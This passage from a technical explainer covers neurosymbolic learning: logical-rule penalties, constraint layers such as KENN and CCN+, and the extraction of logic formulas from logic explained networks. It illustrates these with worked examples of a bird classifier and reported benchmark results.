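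This is the same number that the generator gives for the product's clause form, and the gradients are the same too. They agree because each predicate occurs only once in the rule. With the empty rule cat(x) → cat(x), the semantic loss is zero for every score, because both possibilities satisfy the rule and their probabilities add up to 1. Rules that are equivalent in ordinary logic always have the same semantic loss, so the wording of a rule no longer matters. The drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of combinations can double with each additional predicate. Van Krieken and colleagues note that the method needs an advanced compilation technique to handle larger problems. The semantic loss also divides the correction between the two repairs in the same way as the product, so it can still lower the score for "cat" on a photograph of a cat.

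Logic Tensor Networks, introduced by Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, also use fuzzy logic and first-order rules. Roychowdhury and colleagues describe the method's translation of rules into penalties as the same one that semantic-based regularisation uses, so the analysis of operators applies here too. The main addition is a richer language, in which rules can contain function symbols, so that an expression such as "the owner of x" refers to another object. The system represents objects as lists of numbers on which neural networks operate.

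*From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the 2021 survey, classifies 22 systems that combine neural networks with logic. Semantic-based regularisation and Logic Tensor Networks have the same entries on all seven of the survey's dimensions. The semantic loss differs from both because it uses probability and handles only propositional logic, which has no variables or quantifiers. Ten of the 22 systems use fuzzy logic and the other 12 use probability, so neither approach had displaced the other.

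In 2025 and 2026 these are still mainly research methods for tasks with a fixed set of labels and reliable background knowledge about them. They do not carry over easily to large language models. These models output scores for the next piece of text, and none of those scores stands for a predicate such as "animal", so an engineer would first have to add outputs for the predicates and check whether they detect what they are named for. In an image classifier with named outputs, the penalty takes a few lines of code. It is harder to decide which rules to write, how much weight to give each one, and which operators will make the network learn the right thing from them.

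## What a satisfied constraint tells an observer

Suppose the nature reserve's engineers train a network that scores each photograph for "webbed feet" and "waterbird" side by side, with a penalty for breaking the rule webbed(x) → waterbird(x). The penalty ends up close to zero, and they tell the wardens that the network has learned the rule. They could mean any of these:

- The outputs obey the rule. Whenever the score for "webbed feet" is above 0.5, the score for "waterbird" is too.
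- The network encodes the rule. Its hidden layers, the ones between the pixels and the outputs, represent the two properties and the connection between them.
- The network uses the rule. A duck gets a high score for "waterbird" because the network has detected webbed feet.

The penalty, 1 − Φ_h(f(X)), depends on the weights only through f(X), the network's scores on the available photographs. Two networks with the same scores on these photographs therefore have the same penalty, even if they compute the scores differently.

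One network might detect the feet and base both scores on them. Another might base "webbed feet" on the feet and "waterbird" on water in the background. If every web-footed bird in the training photographs stands at the edge of a lake, both networks satisfy the rule on all of those photographs, but only the first uses it. The engineers could tell the networks apart by painting out the feet and checking whether the "waterbird" score falls, or by testing both on a photograph of a duck on a lawn.

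To test whether a hidden layer encodes a property, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the layer's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it. Training with a penalty may well change what the hidden layers represent, since the gradient passes through them, but a low penalty is weak evidence of such a change.

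### What the image experiments measured

Roychowdhury and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on semantic-based regularisation with deep networks, using three standard collections of photographs. CIFAR-10, the ten-class set with the 33 rules, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups, with 200 rules, such as "trains have wheels". ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, with 3,210 rules. The networks had between 16 and 1,202 layers. Most were residual networks (ResNets), in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers, or a variant called pyramidal networks.

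They applied the rules during training, at prediction time, or both. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified.

| Images and network | No rules | Rules at prediction only | Rules in training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32-layer ResNet | 7.51 | 7.09 | 6.85 | 6.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,202-layer ResNet | 7.93 | 5.17 | 4.91 | 4.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 272-layer pyramidal | 3.31 | 3.30 | 2.70 | 2.61 |
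| CIFAR-100, 32-layer ResNet | 29.5 | 27.4 | 25.8 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 272-layer pyramidal | 16.4 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet, 50-layer ResNet | 24.70 | 24.10 | – | – |
| ImageNet, 200-layer pyramidal | 20.10 | 18.96 | – | – |

Training with the rules reduced the error of every network on both CIFAR collections. Retraining the ImageNet networks in full would have taken too much computation, so the rules were applied to them only at prediction time. The gains varied a lot. The rules removed more than a third of the errors of the 1,202-layer network, which had been overfitting (fitting the training images too closely). For the 272-layer network on CIFAR-10, applying the rules only at prediction corrected a net total of one image in 10,000.

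Roychowdhury and colleagues also conclude that rules help more when labels are scarce, but their results only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, the best combination of methods reduced the 32-layer network's error by 1.01 points with the full training set and by 2.49 points with a tenth of it. As a share of the original error, however, the reduction was 13% with the full set and 9% with a tenth. On CIFAR-100, the reduction was about 4.7 points in both cases. The clearest support comes from ImageNet, where a pyramidal network trained on half the data had an error of 25.0% without the rules and 20.7% with them, close to the 20.1% it had with all the data and no rules.

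It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the logic. Training with rules also used the test images, without their labels, and enforced the rules on them. The networks' extra outputs for categories such as "mammal" may also have helped. The tables don't include a network with the same extra outputs that learns from the unlabelled images in some other way, or one trained with deliberately wrong rules. They also don't show how much results vary between training runs, which matters for differences of a tenth of a point.

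All these figures measure accuracy on the final classes. They don't directly measure how often a network's outputs broke a rule. A network can classify a cat correctly and still give "mammal" a low score, and it can satisfy every rule while mistaking cats for dogs. The figures also don't measure how well people understand the network, although the paper's introduction presents logical rules partly as a remedy for black-box behaviour. One way to test that would be to give people the list of rules and check whether they became better at predicting the network's answers or noticing its mistakes.

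### Why the rules return at prediction time

The Siena group had early doubts about how much a network learns from the penalty. In *Collective Classification using Semantic Based Regularization*, Saccà, Diligenti and Gori (2013) described the original method as using the rules only in training and "hoping" that the parameters would encode them. They proposed applying the rules again at test time and reported better results than the leading methods on several text-categorisation tasks.

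Roychowdhury and colleagues give the same reason more explicitly. There is, they write, "no guarantee that the networks can distill non-trivial inference paths in their weights". A small network may lack the capacity to learn the rules on top of recognising images, while a large one may learn to satisfy them on the training data without generalising. The extra step, collective classification, leaves the trained network unchanged and searches for corrected scores f̄ that stay close to the network's scores f but break fewer rules:

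minimise Σ_k β_k Σ_x L(f_k(x), f̄_k(x)) + Σ_h (1 − Φ_h(f̄(X′)))

Here X′ is the test set, and β_k is the weight given to the network's output for predicate k. In the tuned version, β_k is proportional to that output's accuracy on a separate set of labelled images, so more reliable outputs tend to correct less reliable ones. On CIFAR-100, this tuning lowered the 272-layer network's error from 14.1% to 12.0%.

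Even this step does not guarantee that the final answers satisfy the rules. The earlier photograph scored 0.9 for "cat" and 0.6 for "animal", so the penalty under the Łukasiewicz version of cat(x) → animal(x) is the gap between the scores, 0.3. If L is half the squared change in a score and β is 5 for both predicates, the scores meet at 0.75 and the rule holds completely. If β is 10, they stop at 0.8 and 0.7, because moving them closer would increase the β-weighted L terms by more than it reduced the penalty.

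The last column of the table shows that collective classification reduced the error further for every network. It would have had nothing to correct if the networks' outputs had already satisfied every rule completely, so training had left some rules at least partly broken, even on the images to which it had applied them. An observer who knows only that a network was trained with a certain rule should therefore not assume that its outputs satisfy that rule.

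Text categorisation is an even clearer case, because the network cannot use the rule at all. *Relational Neural Machines* compares several methods on the collection of scientific papers described earlier, with the rule that a paper and the papers it cites belong to the same field. The network receives only the words of a single paper, not its citations. As *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge* points out, semantic-based regularisation does not change this, so it has to enforce the rule at test time. A new paper's citations can therefore affect its classification only through the test-time search, which takes place outside the network.

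The benefit depends on which citations are available. In *Relational Neural Machines* (2020), when no citations connected the training papers with the test papers, accuracy rose only from 64.5% to 65.0% with a tenth of the papers labelled, and from 72.3% to 72.6% with nine tenths labelled. When citations connected the test papers to labelled ones, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 70.3% with a tenth labelled, and from 72.6% to 78.0% with nine tenths labelled.

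Rules are still useful in training. Researchers had concluded in 2007 that constraints matter more at test time than in learning. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data for Entity-Relation Extraction through Probabilistic Constraint Satisfaction* (2021) found the opposite for finding names in a text and the relations between them. Training with the semantic loss gave better models than applying the constraints only at inference, whatever the amount of labelled data. In Roychowdhury and colleagues' experiments on both CIFAR collections, the rules also helped every network more in training than in untuned collective classification. Both of these findings concern accuracy, and a penalty can improve accuracy without making the network obey the rule, let alone use it.

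### How a rule can hold and still tell us little

The rule about webbed feet is trivially true of a sparrow because a sparrow has none. Similarly, a network that never detects webbed feet satisfies the rule on every photograph. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and training can produce a network that satisfies the rule in this way.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed all labels for the digit 6 and supplied a rule instead: if the network classifies an image as a 9 after a rotation of 180 degrees, then the original image is a 6. The rule was meant to teach the network to recognise sixes, but DL2, another method that turns rules into penalties, tended to reduce the penalty by discouraging the answer "9" for all rotated images, including sixes. Takemura and Inoue (2026)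 explain in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* that the network cannot easily recover from this because, once the if-part is always false, the rule provides no gradient for learning what a 6 looks like.

Li and colleagues remedy this by learning how each image should satisfy the rule. They rewrite the rule as "the rotated image is not a 9 OR the original is a 6", give each side a weight, and train the weights along with the network. For sixes, the weights gradually shifted to the second side, and accuracy reached 98.8%, about the same as when training with all the labels.

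We can't simply stop training from lowering the truth value of a rule's if-part. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) concludes that a large part of the useful inferences in van Krieken and colleagues' digit experiments came from this kind of change.

Some rules are vacuously true in nearly every case because of their subject matter. The citation rule, for example, is vacuously true for any two papers that do not cite each other. The collection of 3,312 papers has about 11 million ordered pairs, so if it contained 5,000 citations and all of them crossed between fields, the average truth over all pairs would still be above 0.9995. The experiments in *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge* include only pairs with a citation, which saves computing time and makes the average far more informative.

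Averages can mislead even when a rule applies more often. The next table shows three imaginary networks for the reserve, each tested on the same 10,000 photographs, of which 4,000 show webbed feet. For simplicity, every score is either 0 or 1.

| Network | Photos scored "webbed feet" | Of these, scored "waterbird" | Average truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 3,500 | 0.95 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 0.95 |
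| C | 0 | – | 1.00 |

Network A follows the rule in seven out of eight cases where it applies, and network B in none. Network C has a perfect truth value because it can no longer detect webbed feet. An average of 0.95 could also come from scores that are slightly uncertain on every photograph, with no violations after rounding. To interpret the average, an observer needs to know how often the if-part holds, how often the then-part follows, and which photographs are the exceptions, because network A's 500 failures might be scattered at random or might be every photograph taken at night.

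The average in the training objective covers only the photographs in the data set, although the symbol ∀x suggests a statement about all birds. A network could therefore satisfy the rule on all of these photographs and break it on new ones, for example after the reserve installs infrared cameras. Adding unlabelled photographs to training widens the sample, but the average still covers only the photographs in it.

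Fresh test photographs are more helpful. If the engineers collect 1,000 new ones in which the network detects webbed feet and find no violations, they can be about 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 0.3%, since a higher rate would nearly always have produced at least one. This holds only for photographs from the same source as the sample, so it would not cover those from the infrared cameras.

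### Building the rule into the network

Some methods avoid relying on the penalty by making the rule part of the model. KENN (Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks), the method of *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge*, adds a final layer that adjusts an ordinary network's scores. It takes each rule in the form of an OR, such as "NOT cat OR animal", and raises the options in it, mostly the one that already has the highest score. The layer works with the unbounded numbers v that the sigmoid function turns into scores. Option i increases by

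w · exp(v_i) / Σ_j exp(v_j),

where w is the weight of the rule.

For our photograph, "NOT cat" has a score of 0.1 and "animal" has a score of 0.6, so their values of v are about −2.20 and 0.41. With w = 1, about 93% of the adjustment goes to "animal". The score for "animal" rises from 0.6 to 0.79, while the score for "cat" falls only from 0.9 to 0.89.

Here the model uses the rule in its last step, so we can calculate the rule's effect on a particular photograph and remove it by setting w to zero. Training also sets w, so the model can learn to ignore a rule that does not fit the data, whereas in semantic-based regularisation a person has to choose each rule's strength beforehand. In the experiments on scientific papers, KENN tended to give a field's rule more weight when citations in the training data followed it more often. The weights are therefore some evidence of how much the model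 relies on each rule, although the weight for artificial intelligence, a field whose rule held only about half the time, varied considerably between runs.

KENN can also supply a rule that the original network could not represent. For example, a network without hidden layers cannot compute "exactly one of A and B", whatever penalty it is trained with, but KENN's extra layer can compute it from the appropriate rules.

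But a model that uses a rule may still break it. If w is small, the adjustment may be too weak to matter. Rules can also conflict, because KENN calculates each rule's adjustment separately and then adds them up. With the rules "A OR B" and "NOT B OR C", for example, the first may raise B while the second lowers it. The two adjustments then partly cancel out, and nothing enforces "A OR C", which follows from the two rules. If the network's scores were random, two such rules would conflict in one case out of six, falling to about one in 30 for two rules with three options each.

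Other methods guarantee that the output satisfies the rules. *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* (2024) describes semantic conditioning at inference, which chooses the most probable combination of answers among those that satisfy the rules. Suppose the rule is that every cat is an animal, and a photograph scores 0.6 for "cat" and 0.3 for "animal". Rounding each score would label the photograph "cat" but not "animal", which breaks the rule. If we treat the scores as independent probabilities, "neither" has a probability of 0.28 and "both" has 0.18, so the method answers "neither". If the correct labels always satisfy the rules, the method never turns a correct set of answers into a wrong one.

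Another such layer, CCN+ (Coherent-by-Construction Network+), puts the outputs in a fixed order and adjusts each in turn to fit the earlier ones, as *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) explains. If "cat" comes first, the layer repairs a violation by changing "animal"; if "animal" comes first, it changes "cat". Both orders guarantee the rule, so an observer who knows only that the rule always holds cannot tell which output has overridden the other.

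Until recently, methods with such a guarantee struggled with large problems. *Casper* (2026) presents a layer that keeps the guarantee while adding up more than a thousand handwritten digits. It also solved 66% of Sudoku boards, compared with 25% for the strongest scalable alternative. It still got about a third of the boards wrong, so a model guaranteed to satisfy its constraints can still make many errors.

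### A general statement about outputs

A verified rule is global in one respect, because it concerns every input. It holds without exception if a layer guarantees it, but with a penalty alone it is a statistical claim about inputs like those in a test. Either version may be enough for some people. For example, a regulator who must ensure that a bank's software never approves a loan above a legal limit needs to know about the software's outputs and may not need to know about its weights.

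The rule still places almost no limit on the function that produces those outputs. For each photograph, webbed(x) → waterbird(x) excludes one of four possible pairs of answers. A network that answers "no" to everything satisfies it, and so does one that relies on water in the background. Adding a layer such as CCN+ on top of a network with random weights would make its outputs obey the rule on every photograph, although the network had learned nothing about birds.

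The formula for the reserve's original classifier was more informative because its double arrow fixed the answer for every combination of concepts. From the one-way rule, a warden can infer that a bird scored as web-footed will also count as a waterbird, but not what the network will answer for a heron or which features of the photograph will decide it.

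## Logic explained networks: reading a formula off a trained network

The wardens could use a formula with a double arrow ("if and only if") to work out what their classifier outputs for a heron, but the engineers can impose such a formula on a network only if somebody already knows it. With logic explained networks, the engineers instead choose named concepts, train the network on examples, and then read off a rule that nobody had to write beforehand.

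### From given rules to learned rules

The same group at Siena reversed the approach while keeping much of the mathematics. Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2020), in *A Constraint-Based Approach to Learning and Explanation*, treat each known rule as a constraint on a classifier's outputs and penalise violations, as before. They then add constraints whose content is unknown. Each new constraint is a small neural network, ψ, that takes the classifier's outputs as inputs, and an example satisfies the constraint when ψ outputs 0. Training has to find both the weights of each ψ and the examples it applies to.

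Penalising violations is not enough for this. A ψ that puts out 0 for everything is never violated and tells us nothing, much like the network that satisfied the rule about webbed feet by never detecting any. Ciravegna and colleagues therefore turn the outputs into probabilities, so that each example belongs mostly to the constraint it satisfies best, and maximise the mutual information between examples and constraints:

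(entropy of the average assignment) − (average entropy of the individual assignments)

Entropy measures how evenly a probability is spread. With two constraints, it is ln 2, or about 0.69, for a 50–50 split and 0 when all the probability is on one constraint. If half the photographs clearly satisfy only the first constraint and half only the second, the criterion reaches its maximum, 0.69 − 0 = 0.69. It is 0 if every photograph satisfies only the first (0 − 0) or satisfies both equally well (0.69 − 0.69). A constraint that always holds therefore scores 0, and training has to produce constraints that divide up the data.

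They trained in stages, as the group had done with its kernel machines ten years earlier. They first trained the classifier, then the new constraints with the classifier fixed, then alternated between the two. Their main test used handwritten digits and a network with twelve outputs, one for each digit plus "odd" and "even". A prediction counted as correct only if all twelve outputs were right. With one labelled image per class, the learned constraints raised accuracy from 31.7% to 46.5%, while training everything at once from the start reached only 38.7%. With 100 per class, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 86.7%. The constraints helped because, once the system had discovered them, it also applied them to unlabelled images during training.

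Some of the discovered rules are sensible, such as "nine and not even", which holds for one group of images. Others contain redundant conditions. For example, when each constraint could use six outputs instead of two, one rule included "eight or not eight", which is always true.

A correct rule can also be useless to the person who asked for it. Someone who wants a digit classifier's "even" class explained learns little from the rule that a 0 is not a 2. In *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning*, Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2020) let the user choose which class to explain (FOL is first-order logic, which uses predicates and quantifiers such as "for all"). A ψ network then learns to reproduce that class's score from the other outputs. The class's own score has to be left out of the network's inputs, because otherwise the best rule would be "even if and only if even".

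They tried this on photographs with labels for objects and their parts, and on portraits of celebrities. These are some of the rules:

- Bicycle → Saddle OR Handlebar
- Horse ↔ (Hoof AND Ear) OR (Hoof AND Neck)
- Aeroplane ↔ AeroplaneBody AND NOT Horn
- Male ↔ NOT WearLipstick AND NOT WearNecklace

The first two are what most people would expect. The third includes a condition that every aeroplane would meet. The fourth describes how the celebrities in one collection dress, so a reader who saw it might reasonably stop trusting the classifier on other people's portraits.

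In both 2020 papers, the formula relates outputs to other outputs. Even if the formula is exact, the network may not use that relation, just as it may not use the relation in a constraint it satisfies. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021), which named the method, makes the concepts inputs instead. The network then has the same structure as the reserve's classifier, in which the task predictor f receives only concept scores. Since f has access to a photograph only through those scores, a formula over them is at least about quantities that f works with.

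The method needs only scores between 0 and 1 with names that people understand. The scores can come from a concept encoder, as they do for images, or directly from a table of data. For a set of hospital records, *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) sorted continuous measurements into categories and obtained 90 yes-or-no inputs.

### Extracting the formula

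Once f has finished training, the extraction itself involves no further learning:

1. Run the data set through f, and round every concept score and every output at 0.5.
2. Write the results as a table with one row per example: the rounded concepts, then the rounded output.
3. For each row whose output is 1, write an AND that contains every concept with a 1 as it stands and every concept with a 0 with NOT in front.
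4. Count how many examples produced each AND, and keep the most frequent ones.
5. Join these with OR and simplify the result.

Ciravegna and colleagues illustrate the steps with XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Take a network that has learned XOR over scores between 0 and 1, and give it two examples, with scores (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3). Rounding turns them into (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the network's output rounds to 1 for both. The first row becomes "NOT c1 AND c2" and the second "c1 AND NOT c2". Joined together, they give

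y ↔ (NOT c1 AND c2) OR (c1 AND NOT c2),

which is the definition of XOR. Examples such as (0.1, 0.2) or (0.9, 0.8) have an output of 0 and add no term. A single AND is a local explanation of its own example, and the joined formula is the global one.

Rounding discards the network's confidence. The scores (0.6, 0.3) and (0.99, 0.01) produce the same row, although the first pair is much less certain. The network can even give different answers for two examples in the same row, and then no formula over the rounded concepts can match the network on both.

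*PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) presents software that carries out the whole procedure. The library's sample script trains a small network on the four cases of XOR and extracts the same formula in 44 lines, including comments.

XOR has only four possible rows, so a small data set can easily cover them all. With more concepts, the table is what Barbiero and colleagues call an "empirical truth table": it repeats common rows and lacks the ones that no example happens to fill. To see what follows from this, suppose the reserve's engineers forget the formula for their classifier and try to recover it from photographs. Among the photographs that the classifier labels as waterbirds, they find these rows:

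| Webbed feet | Long legs | Hooked bill | Typical bird | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Duck | 620 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Heron | 310 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Avocet | 55 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Cormorant | 15 |

Joining all four rows and simplifying gives

(longlegs AND NOT hooked) OR (webbed AND NOT longlegs).

The classifier actually follows the formula "webbed OR (longlegs AND NOT hooked)". The extracted formula agrees with this one on every photograph in the collection. They differ for a bird with all three features, because no photograph filled that row of the truth table and the procedure treats a missing row as a "no". The extracted formula will therefore give the wrong prediction of the classifier's output for a flamingo if the concept encoder scores its bent bill as hooked.

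With three concepts, the engineers could prevent this by feeding the missing combination to f directly, since f accepts any three scores. This soon becomes impossible as the number of concepts grows. The bird dataset that Barbiero and colleagues used has 108 concepts after cleaning, which allow about 3 × 10³² combinations, but only 11,788 photographs.

The fourth step, keeping the frequent terms, can remove rows that the data do contain. Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks*, describe several versions. The simplest keeps a fixed number of terms. A greedy version starts with the most frequent term and adds others only if they make the formula more accurate on a separate validation set, and a third version searches all combinations. If the reserve's validation photographs happened to include no cormorants, the greedy version would leave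 the cormorant row out, and the formula would shrink to

(webbed AND NOT hooked) OR (longlegs AND NOT hooked).

Wardens reading this would conclude that a hooked bill rules out a waterbird, which is false of the classifier. The greedy version checks candidate formulas against the true labels, so it can also drop a term that correctly describes the network's behaviour on birds the network misclassifies.

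Simplification, in contrast, replaces a formula with a shorter, logically equivalent one, using standard algorithms such as Quine–McCluskey. Barbiero and colleagues give the example "(person AND nose) OR (NOT person AND nose)", which reduces to "nose".

### The direction of the arrow

The extracted formula describes the network's own output. The user can choose how that output relates to the class by choosing the loss. Let y be the class label, 1 or 0, and f the network's output. The table gives the loss for each type of rule and two examples of what it penalises.

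| Rule | Loss | Waterbird (y = 1) with f = 0.3 | Land bird (y = 0) with f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| class → formula | max(0, y − f) | 0.7 | 0 |
| formula → class | max(0, f − y) | 0 | 0.8 |
| class ↔ formula | absolute value of y − f | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The first type gives a necessary condition. If the rule is "waterbird → webbed OR longlegs", a bird with neither feature can't be a waterbird, but a bird with long legs might not be one either. The second type gives a sufficient condition. Any bird that fits the formula is a waterbird, but some waterbirds may not fit it. The third type gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, and its loss is the sum of the other two losses.

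The rule names can be confusing. Ciravegna and colleagues call "class → formula" an IF rule, but in ordinary English we would say "only if", as in "it is a waterbird only if it has webbed feet or long legs". We would use "if" for the rule they call "only if".

The first loss is the Łukasiewicz penalty from the example of cats and animals, with y and f in place of the two scores. In semantic-based regularisation, a person fixed both sides of the implication, and training adjusted the classifier to satisfy the rule. Here only the left-hand side is fixed, and training searches for a right-hand side that makes the rule true.

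The one-way losses again allow empty solutions. An f that always equals 1 satisfies "class → formula", and an f that always equals 0 satisfies "formula → class". For the first type, *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning* adds the ordinary error on the labels to the loss for ψ, so that a constant output incurs a high loss. However, this extra term also penalises false alarms, which pulls the one-way rule towards a two-way one. The paper's comparison still shows a difference between the types. For cars, the one-way rule is "Car → Backside OR Mirror OR (Window AND NOT Coach)", while the two-way rule is the tighter "Car ↔ Door OR Mirror".

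Most later work uses two-way rules. An ordinary classifier trains with cross-entropy, which is smallest when the output equals the label, so its formula is meant to hold in both directions.

### Classifying, imitating and clustering

A logic explained network can do the classification itself. It learns from the true labels, the wardens use its answers, and the formula describes the model they are using.

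A logic explained network can also imitate another model. Suppose the reserve has bought software whose makers keep the details secret. The engineers can run photographs through it and train a logic explained network on its answers instead of the true labels. The formula then describes the software indirectly. If the imitator agrees with the software on 95% of photographs, and the formula agrees with the imitator on 95%, the formula is guaranteed to agree with the software on only 90%. The imitator and the software may also reach the same answers from different evidence, because the imitator works from named concepts and the software may not. Imitation addresses the kind of access opacity that comes from secrecy, but it recovers only the software's answers.

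When there is no particular class of interest, the network can take all of another model's outputs as inputs and look for regularities among them. This is the arrangement from 2020, which is now a special case.

The remaining use is clustering, which sorts examples into groups without labels. Training maximises the same mutual information as before, with clusters in place of constraints, so that the groups are of similar size and each example clearly belongs to one. The extraction procedure then produces a formula for each group. For measurements of iris flowers, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) give the example "longPetal AND NOT widePetal". Clusters have no names, so the formula is the only description of the group. It can't be wrong about the flowers in the way a formula for a named species can, because there is no outside answer to compare it with, but the clusters may be of no interest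 to a botanist.

### Where to prune

If f uses all of its inputs, the formula can become very long. With 108 concepts, every AND has 108 parts, and hardly any two photographs will share the same AND. The method therefore has to drop some concepts. Its versions differ mainly in where they do this, and each makes a different trade-off.

The ψ network, the design from 2020, limits the number of inputs to every neuron. During or after training, the procedure removes the connection with the smallest weight from each neuron, trains a little more so that the rest can adjust, and repeats this until each neuron has a few inputs left, with a suggested range of two to nine. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, helps by bringing many weights close to zero beforehand. All units use the sigmoid function, so their outputs lie between 0 and 1 and we can round them like concept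 scores.

A neuron with two inputs has a truth table with four rows, so we can translate each neuron into a formula separately, then substitute the hidden neurons' formulas into the output neuron's. *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning* gives an example in which two hidden neurons, here called p and q, feed an output neuron. A, B and C are the network's inputs, and the table gives each neuron's output for every combination of its own two inputs.

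| Inputs | p, from A and B | q, from A and C | Output, from p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

After rounding, p is "A AND NOT B", q is "A OR C", and the output is "p OR NOT q". Substitution gives

(A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND NOT C).

Researchers had extracted rules from neural networks in a similar way since the 1990s, and DeepRED, a 2016 method, did so neuron by neuron for deep networks. The ψ network differs because its training prepares it for translation into formulas. It is also the only version here that gives hidden neurons formulas, so it is the most natural candidate for describing the network's inner steps.

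The table shows a weakness in the translation. When A and B are 1 and C is 0, neuron p outputs 0.0 and q outputs 0.6. The formula rounds q up to 1 and predicts an output of 0.0. But the output neuron receives 0.6. It would output 1.0 if it received 0, and 0.0 if it received 1, so its true output could fall on either side of 0.5. Each further layer adds more rounding. Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) note that the errors add up, and that we can avoid them by rounding only the network's inputs and final output, but then we lose the formulas for hidden neurons.

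The larger drawback is that the network is more limited in what it can learn. A neuron with two inputs can combine very little information, and although deeper networks can build complicated functions from such neurons, those functions are harder to find by training. Barbiero and colleagues attribute the ψ network's lower accuracy to the pruning and the strong L1 penalty, and they consider the loss serious enough to make a plain decision tree more attractive.

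The μ network prunes only the connections between the input concepts and the first hidden layer. A concept that loses all of its connections disappears from the formula. We then build a single truth table from the network's inputs and final outputs. This leaves f more freedom, and the formula can still be short, but it no longer describes the steps in between. When one network serves many classes, they all share the same surviving concepts. A hooked bill may matter for one species and be irrelevant to the next, so a single selection for 200 species will either be long or omit concepts that some species need.

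The hidden units of the ReLU network are rectified linear units, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For a given example, some units are active and the others output zero. If we delete the inactive units for that example only, without permanently removing anything from the network, the remaining multiplications and additions reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs. The weights in that sum show which concepts affected the output for this example.

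A small network shows how this works. Suppose it has two hidden units,

h1 = max(0, 2c1 − c2) and h2 = max(0, c3 − c1),

and its output is the sigmoid of 3h1 + 2h2 − 1. For the scores (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), the first unit is active and the second is not, so the sum inside the sigmoid reduces to 6c1 − 3c2 − 1. The third concept has dropped out. The sum is 4.1, the answer is yes, and the local explanation is "c1 AND NOT c2". For (0.1, 0.8, 0.9), only the second unit is active, and the sum reduces to 2c3 − 2c1 − 1, or 0.6. The answer is again yes, but now the second concept has dropped out, and the explanation is "NOT c1 AND c3".

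The pruning is used only to derive the formula and doesn't change the network, which keeps its full capacity and can be as accurate as an ordinary one. The drawback is a less coherent formula, because its terms use different sets of concepts and each describes one example's route through the network. An L1 penalty, milder than the ψ network's, encourages similar examples to take similar routes. Even with the penalty, each AND term lists the values the relevant concepts had in an example, whether or not the prediction required those values. For instance, joining the two explanations above gives "(c1 AND NOT c2) OR (NOT c1 AND c3)", which excludes an example with scores (1, 1, 0), although the network would accept it with a sum of 6 − 3 − 1 = 2.

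### The entropy layer

Barbiero and colleagues wanted to select concepts separately for each class without the harsh pruning of the ψ network. They gave each class its own copy of a first layer in which increasing one concept's influence reduces that of the others.

For one class, let W_j be the list of weights that lead from concept j to the first hidden layer. The sum of their absolute values is a rough measure of how much the class depends on the concept:

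γ_j = ‖W_j‖₁

If γ_j is zero, the concept has no connection to the rest of the network. To make the concepts compete, the layer turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

α_j = exp(γ_j/τ) / Σ_l exp(γ_l/τ)

The temperature τ is a number that the engineers choose. A high temperature makes the shares nearly equal, and a low one gives almost everything to the largest γ. With a hundred concepts, even the largest share could be tiny, so the layer divides all shares by the largest. The results, which we can think of as gates, lie between 0 and 1, and the most important concept always has a gate of exactly 1:

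gate_j = α_j / max(α)

The layer multiplies each concept score by its gate and then continues like any other layer, with the weights W and a constant b:

h = W(gate × c) + b

For three concepts with γ = (2, 1.8, 0.2) and a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 6.05 and 1.22, which add up to 14.66. The shares α are therefore about (0.50, 0.41, 0.08), and dividing them by the largest gives gates of about (1, 0.82, 0.17).

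To build the formula, a mask keeps only the concepts whose gate is at least 0.5. The first and second concepts pass but the third does not, so it is left out of the truth table and everything derived from it. The network still uses the third concept at 17% strength, and the last column of the table comes from that full computation. Two photographs can therefore match on both concepts in the formula and still get different answers because they differ in the third. Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) group this design with those that prune input concepts, although the original layer only scales weak concepts down and never removes a connection.

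The sum in the softmax cancels when we divide by the largest share, which leaves a simpler expression for the gate:

gate_j = exp((γ_j − γ_max)/τ)

A concept thus stays in the formula if its γ is within τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ, of the largest γ. In the example, the second concept's γ is 0.2 below the largest and the third's is 1.8 below, so the second stays and the third is dropped. With the same weights and a temperature of 5, the gates would be (1, 0.96, 0.70) and all three concepts would stay. At a temperature of 0.2, the gates would be about (1, 0.37, 0.0001) and only the first would stay.

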